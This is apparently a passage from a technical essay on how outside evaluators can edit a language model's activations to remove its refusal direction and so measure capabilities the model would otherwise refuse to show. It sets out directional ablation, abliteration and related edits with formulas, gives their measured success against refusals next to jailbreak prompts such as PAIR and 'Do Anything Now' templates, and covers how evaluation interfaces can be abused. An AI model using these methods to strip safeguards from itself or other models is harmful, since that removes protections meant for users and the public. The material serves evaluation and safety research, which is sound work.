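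That limit can be much tighter if the evaluator downloads averages instead of raw activations. A model of the shape in the example has about 70 billion weights, or 140 GB at two bytes each. A limit that allowed 83 downloads of raw activations would also allow a download of the whole model. With averages, the evaluator could run more than 10,000 such tests before reaching the same total.

Averaging protects the model only if the host also controls how prompts are grouped. An average over one prompt is that prompt's raw activation. An evaluator who gets the average activation for 128 prompts, and then for 127 of the same prompts, can work out the missing prompt's activation by subtraction. The host would need a minimum group size and a rule against nearly identical groups.

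Averages also hide the variation between prompts, which the evaluator needs to spot outliers or to see whether refusal lies along more than one direction. As a compromise, the interface could return z, the position along a chosen direction, for every prompt, layer and token position. This takes about 0.2 MB and would show whether a few unusual prompts accounted for the difference between the groups.

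Neither option hides the evaluator's secret test questions from the host, which has to process the text to run the model. Averages make a leaked results file less dangerous, because reconstructing one question from an average of 128 is much harder than from its own activations. But the evaluator must tell the host which prompts belong in which group, which reveals the comparison. With raw activations, the evaluator could group the prompts privately.

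The evaluator can limit the exposure by finding the refusal direction with published prompts and saving the secret questions for the final scored run. If the interface returns full replies, the answer key can stay on the evaluator's computer. If the host does the scoring, for example by returning the probability of the correct option, it learns the answers too. Bau suggests that neutral organisations could host models for developers and users who don't trust each other. He was concerned about companies' private training data, but the same arrangement would keep test questions away from the developer being tested.

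### Settings that spoil the comparison

An interface that offers all five operations can still produce a misleading result. The filters discussed earlier are one cause, and they distort results more here than in an ordinary test. A filter that checks replies has little to block while the model refuses, but it blocks more once the edit works and the model starts answering. A scorer may then conclude that the edit achieved nothing. The developer should switch filters off for every run or at least mark each reply that a filter stopped.

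Hidden system prompts cause subtler problems. The developer inserts this text before the user's message, and it may contain its own instructions about what to refuse. It also changes the activations and shifts every later token to a higher position, so an evaluator who asks for position 12 from the start may be reading the developer's text. Counting back from the end of the prompt avoids this mistake, provided the developer adds nothing after the user's message. The evaluator still needs to see the system prompt or know that it stayed the same throughout.

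Many services run quantised models, which store numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Quantisation slightly changes the activations and can change the score. A direction found in the full-precision version may not fit the quantised one exactly, so the evaluator should find and test the direction in the same version. They should also ask which version the public uses.

Large models have to be split across several processors, and an edit that reaches only some of them leaves the calculation inconsistent. NDIF assembles the complete activation, applies the researcher's operations, and splits the result up again. vLLM-Lens applies steering on every processor that shares a layer's work but reads activations from only one, because each holds an identical copy of the residual stream. It also has to track which tokens belong to which request, since vLLM processes several requests together. A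 tracking mistake could apply the refusal edit to a control run.

Caching can mix up runs in a similar way. To save time, servers often store the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when the same opening comes up again. If the evaluator runs a question without the edit and then with it, the edited run may reuse unedited results for most of the prompt. If the edited run comes first, the normal run could reuse results that the edit changed. The host needs to turn this reuse off or keep a separate cache for each condition.

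Limits on output length lower the edited model's score most. Suppose the interface cuts replies off at 500 tokens. A refusal fits easily, but a worked solution of 2,000 tokens does not, so tasks that the edit reveals the model can do would count as failures. Models that reason at length may reach the limit before they answer. The evaluator should count cut-off replies separately.

The evaluator can catch many of these faults with a few quick checks before using any secret questions. An edit that subtracts zero should leave the replies essentially unchanged. After a real edit, z should be close to zero at every edited layer and token. Harmless questions of various lengths will reveal cut-offs. These checks detect accidental faults, but a dishonest host could still return false activations.

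### What access developers have granted

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, grades audits on four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. It says that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers granted more access, they usually negotiated a separate contract each time, and the public rarely saw the terms. The paper proposes that deeper audits include access to model internals, in proportion to what each audit is meant to establish.

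Announcements of access are easier to find than accounts of what evaluators did with it. CAISI could have run the evaluations it has completed just by sending the models questions, even where developers had removed the safeguards. Its 2026 agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are announcements of access, and an agreement to evaluate a model doesn't by itself include permission to edit its activations.

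The September 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, also count as announced access until someone reports what those evaluators did. An embedded evaluator might get all five operations, or only some internal documents and the same query window as everyone else. A published evaluation would settle this if it stated which layers the evaluator read, which edits they applied, and whether they ran controls.

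None of this establishes that an outsider has edited the activations of a closed frontier model, but one may have, since the relevant contracts are mostly private.

The developers of vLLM-Lens needed no permission to work on a trillion-parameter model because its weights are public. Developers of closed models have had similar tools for their own staff for years. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal Anthropic system from 2021 that let researchers inspect and modify large models running on a remote cluster. Garçon ran whatever code its users wrote, so each user needed a separate copy of the model for safety. This arrangement is acceptable among colleagues, but a developer opening such a system to outsiders would also have to restrict what code they could run and what data they could take away.

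## Finding the refusal direction and removing it

An evaluator who can edit activations still has to find the direction to edit. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) presented the method that most later work starts from. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post they published two months before the paper, they first looked for the attention heads and other parts of the model that produce refusals. They found a rough outline but learned little from it, so they tried the simpler idea that many different harmful requests might raise the same quantity inside the model, which refuses when that quantity is high. If so, removing the quantity should stop the refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

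Researchers had already used directions to steer models. The post cites one earlier experiment that raised refusals of harmless requests by eight percentage points, and another that changed multiple-choice answers but couldn't stop the model from refusing in open-ended replies. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a direction does stop those refusals.

### Two averages and their difference

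For each model, the researchers took 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. They ran all 256 through the model and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its response.

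At each layer and token position, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted. With h for the harmful average and b for the harmless one,

D = h − b

v = D / |D|

where |D| is the length of D, so that v has length one. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Then D is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average lies at z = 6.4 along this direction and the harmless average at z = 1.4.

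The two groups differ in more than whether the model refuses them, and the model may represent something slightly different from what the labels "harmful" and "harmless" describe. A 2023 post by the research group EleutherAI gives a reason to subtract the groups' averages anyway. Suppose the model scores activations with a linear rule, meaning a weighted sum of their entries, and that this rule predicts the labels at least slightly better than a constant guess would. Moving an activation along D then raises its score whatever the rule's exact weights, and no other direction has a better guaranteed worst case. The proof covers only linear rules and doesn't establish that a given model uses one.

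### Choosing one candidate

With 80 layers and five token positions, this procedure gives 400 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to help choose one direction for each model.

Writing full replies for every candidate would take a long time, so they used a shortcut. Each model they studied tended to start its refusals with the same few words, such as "I cannot". They added up the probabilities of the tokens that start those phrases, P, and computed

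refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

which is above zero when the model is more likely than not to begin with a refusal. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered this number most on the harmful instructions, provided it passed three checks:

- Adding the direction had to make the model likely to refuse the harmless instructions.
- Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged.
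- It could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where an edit might simply block the word "I" or "sorry".

In a later test, the researchers asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat the sentence the original model had used to refuse a request, and it did. This suggests that removing the chosen directions doesn't just block the words used in refusals.

Selection took about an hour for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. The chosen directions came from layers between a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the models, so a setting that works for one model may not work for another. Arditi later called selection the most finicky part of the method.

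The shortcut also depends on refusals that begin predictably. Qwen 3's refusals don't, so an evaluator of such a model would have to generate and grade longer replies. The evaluator should not choose among candidates by their scores on the capability test itself, because picking the best of 400 that way would inflate the capability estimate through luck alone.

### Removing, adding and subtracting

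Directional ablation sets z to zero. For an activation r,

r′ = r − (v · r) v

A harmful request with the activation (5, 5) has z = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Ablation also moves both group averages, (4, 5) and (1, 1), to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), so a linear rule gives the two groups the same average score.

Activation addition uses the whole difference D instead of just its direction:

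r′ = r + D

This moves a harmless request towards the harmful group and should cause a refusal. Subtracting D should do the opposite.

Arditi and colleagues added D only at the layer it came from. But they ablated v at every layer and token position, after both the attention part and the MLP, so that the model could never represent the direction.

Editing every layer isn't always necessary. Arditi reported that in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the study, ablating the direction at four middle layers worked about as well as ablating it at every layer, while editing only earlier or later layers had little effect. An interface that gives access to only some layers might therefore be enough, but the evaluator would first have to find the right ones.

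Subtracting D gets past refusals about as well as ablation but disturbs the model more. In the example, subtraction moves the harmless average from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), with z = −3.6, far from where either group normally lies. Arditi and colleagues measured this disturbance in Llama-3 8B with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text well. The loss on the unedited model's replies to harmless requests was 0.195 without an edit, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. Ablation is therefore the better choice for measuring ability.

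### Why the weights can stay as they are

The same result can come from a permanent change to the model. Each part of a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W and adds the product to the residual stream. Ablating the sum gives

(r + Wx) − v(v · (r + Wx)) = [r − v(v · r)] + [W − v(vᵀW)]x

If earlier edits have already removed v from r, the first bracket is just r. The second bracket is what the layer would have added if its weights had been

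W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

Changing every table of weights that writes to the residual stream in this way has the same effect as removing the refusal direction from the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues call this change weight orthogonalization, and developers and hobbyists often call it abliteration. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for edits to a single component.

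An evaluator who can edit activations through a remote interface doesn't need the edited weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats activation edits and weight edits as mathematically identical, but notes that they suit different threats because an activation edit lasts only while the model runs and a weight edit persists. This matters to a developer because someone could steal a permanently edited copy that no longer refuses, whereas a temporary edit leaves no such copy. Because the two edits are equivalent, results from open models with edited weights are a fair guide to what an activation edit would do to those models.

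However, Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that some models, including recent Gemma and OLMo models, normalise each part's output before adding it to the residual stream. This step can restore some of the direction that the weight edit removed. Editing the residual stream itself avoids this problem because the edit comes after the normalisation.

### When zero is the wrong target

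Setting z to zero makes sense if harmless requests already lie near zero. In the example, their average is 1.4, so ablation pushes a harmful request past the harmless average and also moves harmless requests away from their usual position.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed an alternative, which they call affine concept editing. In its simplest form it is a reference-setting edit that replaces z with the value it has, on average, for harmless requests:

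r′ = r − (v · r) v + (v · b) v

For the activation (5, 5), the first two terms give (0.8, −0.6) as before. The last term adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), so the result is (1.64, 0.52). The table compares the edits on this activation and on the harmless average.

| Edit | Harmful request (5, 5) | Harmless average (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | z = 7 | z = 1.4 |
| Subtract D | (2, 1), z = 2 | (−2, −3), z = −3.6 |
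| Directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6), z = 0 | (0.16, −0.12), z = 0 |
| Reference-setting edit | (1.64, 0.52), z = 1.4 | (1, 1), z = 1.4 |

Only the reference-setting edit leaves the average for harmless requests unchanged. It still changes individual requests, because it moves all of them to 1.4 along the direction.

Marshall and colleagues argue that zero has no special meaning for most concepts, since activations are often far from the origin and a model rarely shows exactly none of a behaviour. Their clearest case is a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which produced symbols and word fragments after ablation but complied in coherent text after the reference-setting edit. They tried their method on ten models, editing one layer near the middle of each. It controlled refusal more predictably than adding a vector, though some models remained hard to control. The harmless average isn't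 a perfect target either, since the edit worked best in Llama 3 8B when it went somewhat past that average.

The choice of edit probably made little difference for the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Arditi explained in an online comment that most harmless prompts had a z of about zero, which is partly why the team tried ablation. An evaluator can check this before choosing an edit by calculating v · b from the averages that the interface returns. If the result is close to zero compared with the gap between the groups, the two edits are almost the same.

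Removing the refusal direction can leave refusals in place or damage the model's output, as Dang and Ngo (2026) show in *Centered Ablation*. They edited only the last layer of eight models, where activations cluster far from the origin. In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations' alignment with the refusal direction averaged 0.32 for harmful requests and −0.28 for harmless ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing the direction sets this alignment to zero, which moves a harmful request only about halfway towards the harmless group. The edited model still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. The edited Gemma-2-9B instead repeated the same words endlessly on half of its prompts.

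Dang and Ngo's own method first removes from v the part that points towards the harmless cluster, then ablates what remains. On the four models where v overlapped most with that cluster, the share of harmless prompts whose answers changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher with the reference-setting edit than with their method.

These failures show that the better target depends on the model and the layer, so an evaluator should try both edits on harmless tasks before scoring anything hazardous. An evaluator can't use these failures to estimate how often the standard method fails, because Arditi and colleagues deliberately avoided the last layers.

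### What the edit did to refusals

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 openly available models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. Ablation sharply reduced refusals in every model. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

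Adding the direction increased refusals on a set of 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

To compare ablation with jailbreak prompts, the researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of how well jailbreaks work. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with, as judged by a classifier. PAIR automatically rewrites the prompt for each request, using only queries to the model. The human-written prompts are the "Do Anything Now" templates that circulate online. All columns except the last use the model's default system prompt.

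| Model | No jailbreak | Human-written prompts | PAIR | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 51.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

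On the Qwen models, removing the direction beat PAIR by 21 to 33 points. It did about as well as GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to each request and reached 79.5% on Qwen 7B. But GCG needs the model's gradients, so an evaluator who can only query a closed model couldn't run GCG directly on it.

The Llama-2 results are much less favourable. With the default system prompt, the edit did worse than PAIR on the two larger models. The edit did far better without the prompt, but the table has no PAIR scores for that condition, so the edit's 79.9% on Llama-2 7B can't fairly be compared with PAIR's 7.5%.

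Llama-2's default system prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, but the wording doesn't fully explain the gap. The edited Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of requests when given the same prompt. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% compliance with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. Some models apparently respond much more strongly to such instructions than others. An evaluator of a closed model should therefore ask the developer to remove the system prompt, or at least test several prompts, because a weak result may otherwise reflect the system prompt rather than a limit of the edit.

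Prompts and edits can have similar effects partly because some prompts also suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found a meaningless string of characters that reliably got Qwen 1.8B to comply with harmful requests. Appending it reduced how strongly the model's activations aligned with the refusal direction, almost to the level seen for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This result comes from one string and one small model, but it suggests that editing the activations may add little where such a prompt works.

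Fine-tuning removed refusals from Llama-3 8B as thoroughly as ablation did, but it required 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Ablation needed only the requests, so an outside evaluator who uses it doesn't have to write hazardous answers or send them to the developer.

Any such test also needs a control direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a direction for a behaviour other than refusal at all 80 layers of a model. When they removed a random direction instead, the wording changed in 42 of 50 replies in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but the behaviour remained. A changed reply is therefore weak evidence that an edit affected the intended behaviour. The researchers also found the direction separately in each half of their data, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. An evaluator can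 run the same check with little extra work.

### Newer models

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger or proprietary models. Young removed refusal directions from the weights of five pairs of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each pair consisting of an older and a newer release. On 972 harmful prompts, the newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones.

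Only the increase in the OLMo pair clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In the Gemma pair, the increase came from requests for malicious code and became a decrease on the public test sets. After one edit, which used the plain difference of averages, Gemma 4 31B refused more often than it had unedited. Young's figures for Gemma and OLMo may also overstate how much refusal an activation edit would leave, because of the normalisation problem described above.

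The 2024 method still works on some recent models, but an evaluator can't assume it will work on any given model. Some later studies find that refusal is spread over several directions. If so, removing only one may leave some of the refusal in place.

### Scores on ordinary tests

Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited versions of each model on standard benchmarks. MMLU covers academic subjects, ARC covers school science, and GSM8K covers grade-school maths. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The table shows the largest model in each family, and also Qwen 7B, whose scores fell the most on MMLU and GSM8K.

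| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
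| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K scores hardly changed for most models. The main exception is Qwen 7B, which is also one of the models on which the edit clearly beat PAIR. Its GSM8K score fell by 6.3 points, or 13% of its original accuracy. If the same loss applied to hazardous tasks, the edit would lower measured capability much as a jailbreak tax does. On the other 12 models, the loss on GSM8K was under 4%, and some scores rose slightly.

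GSM8K is better evidence here than MMLU or ARC because it requires a worked answer. The other two are multiple-choice tests, and Epifantsev and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction barely affected which letter Llama 3.1 8B chose. The researchers also ran the benchmarks without the chat template, so the setting differed slightly from the one in which they measured refusals. Later studies have tested more thoroughly for damage to the model.

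TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models after the edit, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The models may not have lost knowledge, since many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes or misinformation, which are close to what models learn to refuse. When asked why the government hides the truth that UFOs are alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version suggested reasons for the secrecy. The edit seems to have made the model more willing to accept a question's premise. This could also affect capability tests if their tasks contain false assumptions that the model should notice.

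The direction may represent something broader than refusal. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models, the versions before any training to follow instructions or refuse. As in the chat models, the base models' activations already aligned more closely with the direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Refusal training may therefore have used an existing representation of harm or danger. If so, removing the direction could also make a model worse at recognising danger, a skill some laboratory tasks require.

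### Whether the dangerous answers were correct

Arditi and colleagues measured whether the edited models complied with dangerous requests and whether their replies were harmful, but not whether the harmful replies were correct.

Counting refusal phrases doesn't reliably show whether a reply is harmful. Asked for instructions for a weapon, the edited Gemma 7B wrote a confident tutorial using household ingredients, which Llama Guard 2 rated safe. The edited Llama-3 70B agreed to prove that the Earth is flat, then explained that it is round. A count of refusal phrases treats both replies as compliance. It treats a reply from the edited Qwen 72B as a refusal, although the model began by declining and then gave the harmful outline. A reply can also be rated harmful even if its instructions would never work.

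The benchmarks do have answer keys, but almost all their questions are ones the models would have answered anyway, so they provide little evidence about q, the success rate on the tasks a model refuses. Arditi has described refusal as a shallow classifier in front of an intact ability. If so, an edited model should do about as well on refused tasks as its knowledge allows, but these experiments don't test that prediction.

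In the earlier example of 200 tasks, 120 of which the model refused, an edit that cut refusals to 1% would leave two tasks unanswered. The range of possible scores would shrink from 60 percentage points to one, if the other 118 replies were genuine attempts and the evaluator graded them against an answer key.

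## When refusal does not lie along one direction

Many edits leave far more than 1% of refusals in place. A model that still refuses may have the ability being measured, and the edit may have missed part of what makes it refuse. An edit can also change the wording of a refusal without getting the model to answer.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides danger. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions with missing details, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. For each kind, they took 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones, then took the difference between the average activations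 on the two sets, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Small samples don't explain the differences, because directions computed from fresh prompts for the same kind of refusal matched the old ones at about 0.95 or higher. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for refusals over missing details or things the model can't do.

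Adding the directions had much more similar effects. The researchers used 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Gemma refused at least 92% of each group, whichever direction they added. Refusal rates this high leave little room for the directions' effects to differ, although Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern when the directions are added at lower strengths. In Qwen, however, adding the direction for questions with missing details left refusals at about half.

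The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals they produced. Gemma's refusals all cited its limitations as an AI with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethical grounds with the direction for inappropriate topics. The wording of Llama's refusals depended less on the direction.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of recurring features. Some features were active across all kinds of refusal, while others appeared in only one or a few. If every direction contains the shared features, adding any one of the directions will make the model refuse, and the direction's other features will affect how the model words the refusal.

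Removing directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused before the edit but not after it.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
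| One direction from a mix of all eleven kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' statement that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse. The choice of layer may explain some of the low figures. Joad and colleagues used the same layer and token position for all the directions they removed from a given model, whereas Arditi and colleagues picked the best of many candidates. The last row also complicates the claim in the paper's title, because removing the mixed direction, which is still a single direction, eliminated most refusals in all three models.

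Geometry suggests why the mixed direction works better. Suppose refusal can occur along two directions, v and w, with similarity c = v · w, and a request produces an activation of size k along w. Removing v leaves

w · (kw − kcv) = k(1 − c²)

When c = 0.5, removing v leaves 75% of the signal along w. Removing the direction halfway between v and w instead leaves k(1 − c)/2, or 25% of the signal, for a request along either one. If eleven directions all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, removing one leaves 75% of the signal along each of the others, while removing their average leaves about 45% along each of the eleven. How often the model still refuses depends on how strongly it responds to the remaining signal.

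An evaluator whose ablation only partly removes refusal should therefore check which prompts were used to find the direction. A biology test might trigger both safety refusals and refusals to give medical advice, and ablating a direction found from safety prompts alone could leave many of the medical refusals in place.

### Refusals that become deflections

An edited model can stop refusing openly and still not answer. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma 2 9B responds to harmful requests and to questions about its hidden instructions, such as its system prompt. At one layer near the middle of the model, they used a sparse autoencoder to switch off the 250 features most closely associated with each kind of prompt, rather than removing a whole direction.

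They then scored the replies with a simple program that searched for typical refusal wording. Separately, a language model sorted replies into open refusals, deflections (which change the subject or framing without declining) and neither. The table gives percentages, and those for the language model's labels are based on 20 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Features | Refusals by wording | Open refusal | Deflection | Neither |
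|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | On | 100 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions | Off | 35 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful requests | On | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests | Off | 55 | 70 | 5 | 25 |

When replies were judged by their wording, Gemma answered 65% of the questions about its instructions after the edit. But the language model classed only two of the 20 replies (10%) as something other than refusal or deflection. It also rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The average rose by only 0.2 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55), so the edit may not have made Gemma disclose anything more.

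Harmful requests produced fewer deflections, but the wording search still overstated compliance after the edit, giving 45% instead of 25%. When Khindkar and Povarova edited a later layer instead, deflections of harmful requests rose to 15%. Gemma often replaced "I cannot provide instructions" with a warning that the request was dangerous.

These figures don't show how often ordinary directional ablation causes deflection, because the samples are small and switching off features at one layer is a weaker edit than removing a direction at every layer. Some of the questions may also have had no answer, since a model without a system prompt can't reveal one.

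Even so, mistaking deflections for attempts could badly distort a capability estimate. If the proportions for hidden instructions applied to the 120 refused tasks in the running example, a wording search would count 78 of them as attempts, when only 12 were. If the model solved eight of those 12, its total would be 64 successes out of 200. The evaluator would treat the 66 deflections and unrecognised refusals as wrong answers and report a score between 32% and 53%. The correct range is 32% to 86%, because the model still hasn't attempted those 66 tasks.

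*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) checked a phrase search against human labels on 50 replies from a reasoning model. The phrase search caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. But *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety classifiers also rate evasive, off-topic and garbled replies as safe, so an evaluator who relies on one could mistake a damaged model for one that still refuses. Deflections and garbled replies need their own categories, and people should check a sample of the labels.

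### What the direction stands for

The refusal direction could represent the harmfulness of a request, the tone of a refusal, or the choice to refuse. Removing the choice to refuse would come closest to what an evaluator needs. Removing a representation of harm might make the model worse at tasks that require it to recognise danger, and removing only the tone would produce replies that sound willing but still withhold the answer.

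Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations already align more closely with the refusal direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones, which suggested that the direction represents harm. But Joad and colleagues note that base models also refuse. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Removing each chat model's direction from its base model sharply reduced refusals in Qwen and Gemma. The direction in a base model could therefore reflect an early tendency to refuse rather than represent harm.

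Unlike in the two newer models, removing the direction barely changed how often the LLaMA 1 base model refused. Its refusals were often short and blunt. LLaMA 1's training data came almost entirely from before ChatGPT's release, whereas the newer models may have learned to refuse partly from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. Refusal training seems to strengthen an existing mechanism in some models and may build a largely new one in others.

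Other evidence suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Khindkar and Povarova report that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found harmfulness represented mainly at the last token of the instruction, and refusal at the template tokens after it. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from those later tokens, which supports the interpretation that the directions represent a choice to refuse.

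Models also decline questions when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each. In six models, the similarity between the two refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. This suggests that the safety refusal direction doesn't represent only harm, because such a direction should have little to do with questions about people who don't exist.

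Safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals overlap only partly, however. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 81–86% accurate on "I don't know" refusals, but one trained on "I don't know" refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The differences grew in the later layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the model first commits to refusing and then represents the reason. If so, removing the shared part could also make a model guess at questions it would otherwise admit it can't answer.

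Their similarities are higher than most that Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because matched prompts remove differences in topic. Choosing the layer with the greatest agreement also raises the similarities.

There is good evidence that the direction also affects tone. Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests to Gemma's activations on questions about its hidden instructions. Gemma kept refusing over 80% of the time, but the rate of words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. Some of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the count included.

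A stronger version of this argument holds that the direction mostly tracks whether a sentence is a command or a statement, and has little to do with danger. One test used sentences that differed in a word or two, such as instructions for making a bomb or a candle, each written as a command and as a statement. In nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, the form of the sentence explained far more of its position along the direction than its harmfulness did. But the test derived its direction from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", not from harmful and harmless requests, so the direction could easily have picked up phrasing. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests that were both mainly instructions, so the difference between commands and statements probably explains little of their direction.

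The direction seems to combine the choice to decline with some of the usual reasons and wording for declining. The mix probably varies between models and with the prompts used to find the direction.

### Reasoning and mixture-of-experts models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can restore a refusal that an edit has weakened. Yang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The unedited model refused all 100 harmful requests in the test. They then subtracted its refusal direction under several conditions.

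| Edit during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Kept from the unedited run | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again with the edit on | 94% |
| No | Taken from the edited run | 48% |

An evaluator who applies the edit only during the final answer would therefore miss most of the effect. The interface has to apply the edit while the model reasons, and the evaluator can't safely reuse reasoning from an earlier run. The last row also shows that text written during an edited run can influence the model after the edit ends, so a control run must start without that text.

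In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so refusal could also depend on which ones it picks. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream brought compliance with harmful requests to between 66% and 94%, depending on the model and system prompt. Without a system prompt, GPT-OSS's compliance rose from 10% to 94%.

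The method still works because the chosen experts all add their outputs to the same residual stream. On average, a direction taken from a single expert achieved 78% of the full edit's compliance rate when the researchers could choose any layer, but 54% when they had to use the same layer as the full edit. These averages overstate the effect of the single-expert edit because they include compliance that existed before any edit. Without a system prompt, the unedited OLMoE already complied with 64% of the requests, which is 71% of the rate it reached with the full edit.

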